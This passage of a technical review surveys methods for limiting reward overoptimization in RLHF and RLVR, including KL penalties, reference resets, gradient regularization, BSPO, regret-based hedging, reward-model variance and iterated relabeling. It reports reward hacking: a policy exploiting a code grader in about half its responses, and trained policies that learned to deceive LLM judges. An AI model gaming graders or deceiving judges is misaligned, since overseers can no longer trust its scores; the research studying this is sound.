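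*ARMOR* resumed training from the best checkpoint and used that checkpoint as the reference. Holding the policy near the original base model had made performance deteriorate quickly. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later. With β at 1.0, it held steady but stopped improving. A second KL estimator gave the same pattern, so the choice of estimator does not seem to be the cause.

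The team also measured the divergence in both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β sharply reduced the usual divergence, but the reverse divergence fell much more slowly. The reverse divergence averages over the reference's responses, so it reflects good solutions that the policy has abandoned. The penalty therefore did much less to keep the policy from dropping good solutions.

At β = 1.0 the penalty suppressed harmful and useful changes alike. It preserved what the policy had already learned but prevented a further gain of about six points. That gain was possible, since the paper's own method reached 43.0% from the same checkpoint. The strong constraint therefore helps only a developer who would otherwise have let the run collapse, and keeping the best checkpoint would have achieved the same result.

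### Graders that a policy can exploit

Code graders and answer checkers can also be poor rewards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a grader that the model could exploit. Without regularization, the policy exploited the grader in 49.8% of its responses when tested with the same system prompt as in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every system prompt tested. Another regularizer in the paper removed nearly all of the exploitation and kept most of the accuracy gain, which shows that the grader still provided a useful signal that the KL penalty had blocked along with the exploit.

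Some graders contain no useful signal to recover. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes checkers that make random mistakes, using the difference

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. When J is positive, noise mostly slows training without changing the outcome much. When J is zero or negative, further training stalls or makes the policy worse. A KL penalty can prevent the most extreme collapse in that case, but the policy still has nothing to learn from the checker. The paper recommends estimating J early and using the penalty only for stability.

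*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) sets β according to the reward. The method rewards a model for giving similar answers to different wordings of a question, which a model could achieve by always giving the same useless answer. When the reward also compares answers with known correct ones, the paper recommends β = 0. For long answers without a known correct version, it recommends starting at 0.05 and choosing β by a separate judge's accuracy scores, because the training reward always rises as β falls.

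The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. Their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The wrong answer received an average of 12.8% of the probability that the untrained policy gave to the two accepted answers.

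When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. Each wrong answer earned a reward on only one of the 64 problems. Because all the problems shared one network, training on the other 63 made that answer less likely everywhere. A penalty with β = 0.3 undid this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The checker gives correct answers and accepted wrong answers the same score, so the optimal policy under the penalty produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy.

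When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the sharing had the opposite effect. At a moderate learning rate, results varied widely between seeds, with an average share of 16.0%. At a higher rate, the share rose by about 60 percentage points. Keeping the reference's proportions would then have been protective. Both checkers accept the same number of wrong answers, so a developer could not have predicted from the error rate alone whether the KL penalty would help or harm.

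## Moving the reference model and other alternatives to a fixed anchor

A fixed reference model ties the policy to its starting point for the whole run, even after training has produced a better policy. In several of the experiments above, a penalty strong enough to prevent a collapse also prevented further improvement. Some researchers have responded by moving the reference during training, while others restrict the policy without using its distance from the reference.

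### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. Training starts with the usual KL penalty toward the SFT model. After a set number of steps, the reset returns the KL divergence to zero, and training continues with the same β. Ackermann and colleagues usually reset every 200 steps.

The optimal-policy formula shows what this should achieve. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). That policy then serves as the reference for the second round, whose optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, which take k − 1 resets,

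π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/k))

This is also the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k.

In the earlier example, a good answer started with a 1% share and scored only 0.2 points above the mediocre one. At β = 0.22, one round of training raises its share to 2.4%, and four more rounds, with the reference reset before each, raise it to 6%, 13%, 28% and 49%. Resets can therefore move a policy that compressed scores had kept near the original reference, but dividing β by five can do the same.

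The policy's KL divergence from the SFT model grows with the square of the number of rounds. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, each round ends 2 nats from its own reference, but after five rounds the policy is 50 nats from the SFT model. The KL term in the objective stays small throughout, so it is worth logging the divergence from the SFT model separately.

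### The same optimum but different results

Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed reference on summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 278,000 comparisons for training the proxies, and also judged how often each policy's summaries beat the human-written ones:

| Policy | SFT model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
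| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for the smaller model in each family and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. The fixed penalty already worked well for that model, so there may have been little left to improve.

The β/k equivalence cannot explain these gains. Under the formula, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should match a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 after five rounds, or 1,000 steps. Two such runs with Pythia 1B had similar proxy rewards at around step 1,200, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The two runs had evidently produced different policies that the reward model scored about equally.

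None of the fixed coefficients the team tried with Pythia 1B matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, which gives each round the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but still worse than the resets.

The derivation assumes that each round reaches its optimum, but real runs stop short of it, so their results depend on the route they take. Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead training toward flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly change its reward. In their Pythia 1B run, the gradient spiked after each reset and shrank once the reward leveled off. As it shrank, the reward became less sensitive to random changes in the weights. The reward model's loss on the policy's own summaries also fell, so the next round started with a reward model that was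 more accurate for the current policy. Longer rounds also gave a better gold reward for the same KL, as this explanation predicts. Resets seem to have moved the policy to a better curve of gold reward against KL, whereas changing β in Gao and colleagues' sweep only moved it along a single curve.

On AlpacaFarm, the benefit mostly disappeared. Compared with the best fixed penalty, resets scored 0.5 points higher for the 0.5B model, 0.5 lower for the 1.5B model and 3.6 lower for the 3B model. Early stopping allowed only a few resets in those runs.

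### Earlier uses of a moving reference

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model. One version of its method, TR-DPO, copies the policy into the reference every τ steps, and the other blends a fraction α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step.

Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to fix a known problem with DPO: it often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and the lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the data. Let s be the gap between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference, multiplied by β. Part of the curvature of the DPO loss is proportional to σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is 0.25 when s = 0 but only 0.007 when s = 5. They suggest that this flattening makes a bad trend hard to reverse late in training. Updating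 the reference brings s back toward zero and restores the curvature. Results on a toy problem supported the hypothesis.

TR-DPO's results on real tasks were positive overall but uneven. When GPT-4 compared it with ordinary DPO on 500 dialogue prompts, the blending version won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but won 35.0% and lost 40.6% with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, copying the policy into the reference model every 32 steps raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 base model from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7%. The team took the 18.2% from another paper whose setup they had replicated.

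Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that TR-DPO gave better responses than DPO at the same large KL from the SFT model, and that lowering β did not achieve this. Ackermann and colleagues saw much less benefit in their summarization tests, where TR-DPO's win rate was within 2 points of DPO's for all four models. They suspect that resets help mainly when there is a separate reward model whose errors training could exploit.

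In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reset the reference for another reason. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on math, code, puzzles and other tasks with automatically checked rewards. They kept a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because it helped preserve variety in the model's responses. But as training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank.

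When ProRL extended its first training run, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. ProRL then reset the reference model and resumed with the same data and settings, and validation scores improved again. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which could have helped on its own. Several later resets coincided with new data, changes to the reward or more samples per prompt, so the final gains, such as 14.7 points on math, can't be attributed to the resets alone.

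In the summarization tests, a smaller or falling β did not work as well as a reset, which suggests that a dominant KL term is not the whole problem. However, those tests used learned reward models and much larger KL coefficients than the NVIDIA runs.

### Penalizing steep gradients

If resets work by leading training to flatter regions, a penalty can aim for flatness directly. Ackermann and colleagues call this gradient regularization. They drop the KL term and maximize

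J − (γ/2) · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a peak with curvature a, the gradient at distance d from the top is a·d, so the penalty grows as a²d². At the same distance, a peak ten times as sharp incurs a penalty a hundred times as large. Training never sits exactly on top of a peak, so this favors the flatter one.

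Following the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The team instead computes the gradient g at the current weights φ, takes a tiny trial step along it and computes the gradient again:

½ ∇‖g‖² ≈ [g(φ + ε·g) − g(φ)] / ε

They then restore the weights and subtract γ times this estimate from the ordinary update. Both gradients use the same sampled responses. In their math runs, the extra work lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

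The argument that flat regions make the reward model more accurate has three steps. Gradient regularization favors policies whose reward hardly changes when their weights change slightly. For such a policy, the proxy reward should also change little between similar responses. Finally, if similar responses have similar true quality, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error. Let P be the share of sampled pairs that are similar but have proxy scores more than K points apart, and let D be the largest true gap that such similar responses can have. If K is greater than D, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

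2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.02.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a bell curve around one of them, but neither holds for language models. Similar responses can also differ greatly in true quality, since changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. And the theorem shows only that sharp regions imply errors, not that flat regions are accurate. A reward model whose scores rise gently with length could be wrong over a wide, flat region, and gradient regularization might even steer the policy there.

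Despite these gaps, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all the team's main comparisons. On AlpacaFarm, it won by 1.6 points for the two smaller models and 6.4 for the 3B model. On GSM8K with the weak LLM judge, it reached 41.0% accuracy for the 0.5B policy and 67.8% for the 1.5B policy, about 17 and 12 points more than the KL penalty. When the reward was an exact check, it raised the smaller policy's accuracy 4 points above the unpenalized run, whereas the KL penalty lowered it.

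The GSM8K comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the team tried two learning rates for it and did not tune β for the KL penalty. The method may also be less reliable for summarization. In side experiments with Pythia 1B, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a fixed reference and 78.1% for resets, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

### Combining the original and current policies

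Besides the reference penalty, PPO restricts the policy by clipping each update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction from its value under the current policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* argues that clipping and the reference penalty together confine each update to policies near both the current policy and the SFT model. As the current policy moves away from the SFT model, fewer policies are near both, which can exclude good policies that training could otherwise reach safely.

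The paper's remedy is to put both restrictions into one penalty:

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)]

Here π_0 is the SFT model, π_t is the current policy, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each gets. The weighted penalty is equivalent to a single KL penalty toward a blended reference proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α). If the SFT model gives a good answer 1% of the time, the current policy gives it 50% of the time, and α is 0.1, the blended reference gives it 39% of the time. Keeping the good answer then incurs a much smaller KL penalty than it would with the SFT model as the reference.

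The blend still limits the total drift. If each update reached its optimum, the policy would stop changing when π_t = π, which requires

π ∝ π_0^α · π^(1−α) · exp(r/β), and therefore π ∝ π_0 · exp(r/(αβ))

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient αβ, or 0.005 when α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Repeated resets have no such stopping point, because their effective coefficient keeps falling toward zero. The same is true of the blend when α = 0. In the paper's experiments, lowering α improved performance, but at α = 0 the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended properly. The algorithm rescales rewards within each batch, so αβ is only a rough guide to its behavior.

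A penalty toward a recent policy can stabilize training on its own. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch using GRPO with a penalty toward the policy that had generated the latest samples. Without this penalty, the error rate rose during training when rewards were sparse. But stable updates do not protect against a faulty reward, as the overlong responses at α = 0 illustrate.

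On a helpfulness task, adding the combined penalty to PPO raised its win rate against the starting model from 80.9% to 90.4%. With the penalty added and clipping removed, the win rate was 88.4%, so clipping does not seem to have been limiting PPO's win rate. Clipping also restricts only the size of each step, so several updates can reach a policy that one cannot. The gain seems more likely to have come from a weaker pull toward the SFT model.

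The paper also introduces an algorithm called DAR, which trains the policy to imitate its own samples with a weight of

(π_0/π_t)^α · exp(A/β)

where A is the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the average for its prompt. Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarization (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were nearly level on harmlessness. A reinforcement-learning version of the same objective was unstable, so DAR's success probably owes something to its imitation loss as well as to the blended reference. DAR also appeared to earn more reward per nat than its competitors, but the paper measured its divergence from the blended reference. That reference moves with the policy, which makes the comparison favorable to DAR.

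### Penalizing only unfamiliar responses

A KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, which is only a rough guide to where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to identify the reliable region directly. The method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), penalizes only responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

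To recognize such responses, they train the reward model to predict the next token in its training responses as well as to score them. A response counts as supported if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1 in 10,000, given the preceding text. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. The gap was 18 points in this run, and 9 and 16 points in two repeats.

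PPO uses a value model to estimate the reward that a partly written response will eventually receive. BSPO sets this value to −15 after any unsupported token, below any reward in the experiment, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. This doesn't change the values for a policy that stays within the supported region. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and an exact test of support, BSPO keeps improving the policy until it reaches the best one in that region according to the reward model. A KL or chi-squared penalty also discourages supported improvements if they are rare under the reference model.

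The BSPO experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model against proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The gold reward rose throughout the BSPO runs, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. BSPO also remained effective at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline. In a separate test that used GPT-4o in place of human judges, the BSPO policy beat the starting model 61.5% of the time after 158 steps, compared with 46.8% for ordinary PPO.

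The test of support is still crude. A response can pass even if every token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which makes a 300-token response extraordinarily unlikely as a whole. The test can also reject a good response because nothing like it appears in the data. Improvement was also slower when the threshold was ten times larger or a thousand times smaller.

BSPO does not address the proxy's errors on supported responses, and even among these the proxy misranked about a quarter of pairs. Dai and colleagues say they assume a well-trained reward model. When they added 15% label noise to its training data, every method they tested, including BSPO, ended with a lower gold reward.

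### Errors that become part of the reference

None of these methods adds information about what people want. They can steer the policy away from some of the reward model's errors, but they cannot correct its ranking. Resets can even reinforce a systematic error. Take the earlier example in which a good answer starts at 1% and a bad one at 0.1%, and the reward model scores the good one 0.2 points above the mediocre answer but the bad one 0.5 points above it. With β = 0.22 and a reset after every round, the formula gives:

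| Rounds completed | Good answer | Bad answer | Average true reward, relative to the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.9% | +0.01 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 8.2% | −0.03 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 44.5% | −0.37 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 86.6% | −0.83 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 97.8% | −0.97 |

After three rounds, the bad answer is 445 times as common as it was under the original reference. If that reference were still in place, the penalty for each bad answer would be about 1.3 points. A reset removes this penalty, and the KL term then discourages the policy from moving away from the bad answer. Real training can depart from the formula, as the summarization runs did, but a reset works the same way whether the policy has improved or picked up an error.

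Gradient regularization and BSPO can miss the same kind of error. If the comparisons include plenty of long answers and the reward model's scores rise smoothly with length, the errors occur where the reward is flat and the answers resemble the training data. Letting the policy move further does not help either once it has used up the information in the comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the data limit the true improvement any policy can achieve, whatever its reference.

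The three 1.5B runs on AlpacaFarm suggest that the reward model matters more than the choice of method. The fixed penalty, resets and gradient regularization each won at least 38.5% of comparisons with the most accurate reward model, but no more than 29.2% with the other two. With any one reward model, the methods differed by at most 6 points. The runs also used different SFT models, which may explain part of the gap between them.

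## Improving the reward model first

The methods in the previous section do not change how the reward model ranks responses. Wang and colleagues argue for correcting the reward first. They call KL regularization "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the harm a wrong reward can do, but training still optimizes the policy for that reward within the limit.

The Gaussian formula for the true gain also supports improving the reward model first, since tripling the model's correlation with true quality triples the gain at the same KL. The obvious objection is that a better reward model requires new labels, a larger model or more computation, whereas changing β takes one line in a configuration file. A KL limit may still be useful after the reward has improved, because no correction removes every error.

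### Hedging against regret

The correction that Wang and colleagues propose needs no new preference labels. It allows the true rewards to differ from the proxy scores by up to δ points in total across all the responses to a prompt. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret means the shortfall from the best policy for the same rewards. The solution maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − max over y of [r(y) − δ·π(y)]

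The second term is largest for a response that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. If the proxy has underrated that response by δ points, the policy loses the most by giving it so rarely. The best policy therefore keeps some probability on each response that scores close to the top one.

Robust optimization more often maximizes the worst-case reward itself, which leads to a more cautious policy. Suppose three responses score 3, 2.8 and 1:

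| δ | Smallest worst-case regret | Largest worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 5 | 48%, 44%, 8% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

At δ = 5, maximizing the worst-case reward ignores the scores and gives the poor response a third of the time, while minimizing regret still uses the ranking.

Listing every possible response during training is infeasible, so the algorithm adds a bonus to the proxy reward of each sampled response. The bonus is larger for responses that score well and are rare within the sampled group. It also grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference, which the algorithm uses to measure uncertainty and does not penalize.

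Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a small proxy reward model that agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. With the regret correction, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The peak was 0.96 for BSPO and 0.79 for the version that maximized worst-case reward.

Every run had a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiment doesn't compare the correction with a KL penalty, and their argument depends on that comparison. They also used the gold model to choose δ and tune other settings. A developer would need some trusted measure of quality to do the same.

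The correction cannot reverse a wrong ranking either. In the exact solution, the top-scoring response gets at least as much probability as any other. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one and a mediocre one, the policy gives the bad answer at least a third of the time, whatever δ is.

A side experiment offers better support for improving the reward model. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with proxies that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% and 95.2% of pairs. Overoptimization was most severe with the weakest proxy. With the strongest, all the methods had similar gold rewards, so the choice of safeguard mattered much less. Raising the small proxy's agreement from 73.6% to 85.7% took 20,000 gold-labeled comparisons of freshly sampled responses. However, the strongest proxy and the gold model share an architecture, so they may also share errors that can't be detected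 by comparing them.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still train a policy very slowly.

Two responses are enough to see why. Let the policy give A with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the parameter that training adjusts, and let A score g points more than B. Then

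slope of the average reward with respect to θ = p(1 − p)·g

reward variance = p(1 − p)·g²

Dividing the gap g by five leaves the ranking unchanged but also divides the slope by five. With small steps and no KL penalty, raising A from 1% to 50% then takes five times as long.

The theorem covers any policy that picks tokens through a softmax, as language models do. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

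(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. The analysis assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because the result gives only a minimum time.

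A second theorem covers simplified policies with a separate parameter for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and another that raises it quickly despite misranking almost every pair of responses. The inaccurate model scores one very good response far above all the others, and its mistakes among those others hardly affect training.

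The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose answers A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that sometimes gives A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The second model is better for a policy that sometimes gives B but almost never A. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy.

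A reward model that distinguishes more sharply between the responses this particular policy gives will help. Scaling up the scores also raises the variance, but it doesn't help, because it amounts to lowering β and raising the learning rate.

### Reward variance in practice

To test the theory, the same paper's team trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They built five proxies that differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. A further reward kept the gold model's ranking but compressed its scores. The team put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance:

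| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations partly reflect the design, which compared only a few reward models and included one built to be accurate but with low reward variance, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful.

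In the first two passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward. With longer training, training on a proxy made the gold reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. The more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Variance therefore seems to matter most when training time is short, while accuracy seems to matter most when the KL budget is tight or the run is long enough to overoptimize.

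The team also trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The one with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the highest variance for every policy. It raised the proxy reward the most, but without a matching rise in the gold reward.

### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well its benchmark predicts the results of using a reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including math, safety and factual accuracy. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

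The benchmark predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well. Across 113 reward models, its score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other tests, when each reward model chose among 16 responses from the same language model. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so low variance does no harm. It also stays within 1.8 nats of the starting model, where responses are less likely to be unfamiliar to the reward model.

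Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models with β = 0.05. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version.

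This plateau could mean that reward models above a certain quality are interchangeable, or that something else was limiting the policy. The KL penalty may have been the limit, since a tight constraint could stop the policy from using a better reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues tried a looser penalty (β = 0.0325) only with reward models that did not suit the policy, and it made little difference.

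Those unsuitable reward models included some of the highest scorers. They started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy but was later trained differently, and the policies trained on them often failed to improve. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model.

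### Judges that agree equally well

Agreement measured on a fixed set of responses can miss even larger differences. Liu and colleagues compared judges that output a score immediately with reasoning judges, which write out an analysis first. The judge in their KL sweep was of the first kind. It agreed closely with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, but led to reward hacking at every KL weight they tried.

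Both kinds of judge started from Qwen3 models and learned to predict the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. This second stage mainly taught them to finish their answers in the right format.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
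|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning |
| Reasoning, 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | High |

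Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86, but their policies had three different outcomes. Rubrics, lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt, raised agreement slightly above that of the best reasoning judge but did not prevent the collapse. Making the non-reasoning judge larger delayed the collapse and raised the peak. More reasoning helped, as did access to the gold judge's reasoning. Reasoning also helped judges that compared two responses, which were 94.8% accurate with it and 90.0% without.

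The winning policies had learned to deceive LLM judges, including the gold judge, so their high gold scores did not mean their responses had improved. The experiment therefore shows which judges best reproduce the gold judge's scores during training, including the wrong ones. By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the smaller judges may also have acquired its weaknesses, although Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A developer needs another check on the final responses, such as reading a sample, before treating a gold score as evidence of improvement.

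### Relabeling the policy's own responses

Iterated RLHF is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Developers collect new comparisons between the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and then train the policy again.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve, d(a − b·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k. One round then gains (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), and all k together gain

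d(a − b·ln d) + b·d·ln k

Relabeling thus adds b·d·ln k. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaked at 1.36 after 7.4 nats. Splitting the same distance into four rounds adds 1.88, for a total of 3.24.

The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. These assumptions are generous. Under them, each round repeats the first round's curve from the start, so ten rounds could gain ten times as much as the best single round. The formula must also fail for very large k, because the curve does not hold at tiny distances. Relabeling also does not reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to a, such as those from random noise in the scores.

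Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model against 70-million-parameter reward models, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty did little to protect the policy from overoptimisation.

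In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences in the runs that restarted from the SFT model each round. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

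Pooling gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so its success doesn't show that labeling fresh responses is better than adding more labels of the old kind. But a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. This suggests that labeling the current policy's responses helps even without more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combining them worked better when the reward models were larger.

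Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. A new reward model can give a bad behavior a lower score, but a policy whose outputs have lost their variety rarely samples the alternatives.

Restarting also means that distances from different rounds cannot be summed, so these results do not directly test Gao and colleagues' formula. The diminishing gains are at least consistent with the formula, since at a fixed total distance ln k rises by 0.69 in the second round but only 0.29 in the fourth.

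### Costs and errors that remain

Relabeling is more expensive than a single large round of annotation. The later responses come from policies that do not exist yet, so training has to wait for each new batch of labels. Pooling also means training the reward model on more data each round. Over four rounds, that adds up to ten batches' worth of comparisons instead of four. But true quality grows only about logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so money is likely better spent on labels that target the current policy's errors than on a much larger set of the original kind.

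Reasoning judges reduce annotation costs but require more computing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best judge wrote about 980 tokens per rating. The team used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours per run. Judges that compared pairs took roughly six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses sampled per prompt.

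Some errors remain no matter how many labels a developer buys. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers may choose responses that only appear to do what they want, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

More labels average out random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted Bradley–Terry model scores the wrong answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. At β = 0.02, that gap multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 600 million. Correcting this error takes a different kind of judgment, such as labels from people who have checked the facts. Until then, a stronger KL penalty limits the damage. At β = 2, the same gap raises the odds by only 22%, although a real improvement with the same score advantage would gain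 just as little.

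## Switching to verifiable rewards

Relabeling cannot correct a mistake that most labelers share, but for some tasks developers don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare the policy's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run tests on code, and score the response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in such rewards. They trace the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to the Tülu 3 recipe and credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical reason for using RLVR. Every prompt in its training data could be checked automatically, so the team did not have to train a reward model whose noise could dominate the gradient.

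The switch also weakens the main argument for a KL constraint, which is that it keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on. A rule that compares two numbers is not trained on comparisons, so it does not become less accurate just because the policy moves away from the reference policy.

### The optimal policy under a 0–1 reward

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With a reward of 0 or 1, correct responses all get the same factor and wrong ones get a factor of 1, so

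odds of a correct answer = e^(1/β) × odds under the reference

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. At β = 1, the odds of solving it rise by a factor of 2.7, so the pass rate reaches only 2.7%. At β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so the pass rate reaches 99.6%.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, turns the formula around to find the β that takes a starting pass rate A to a target μ:

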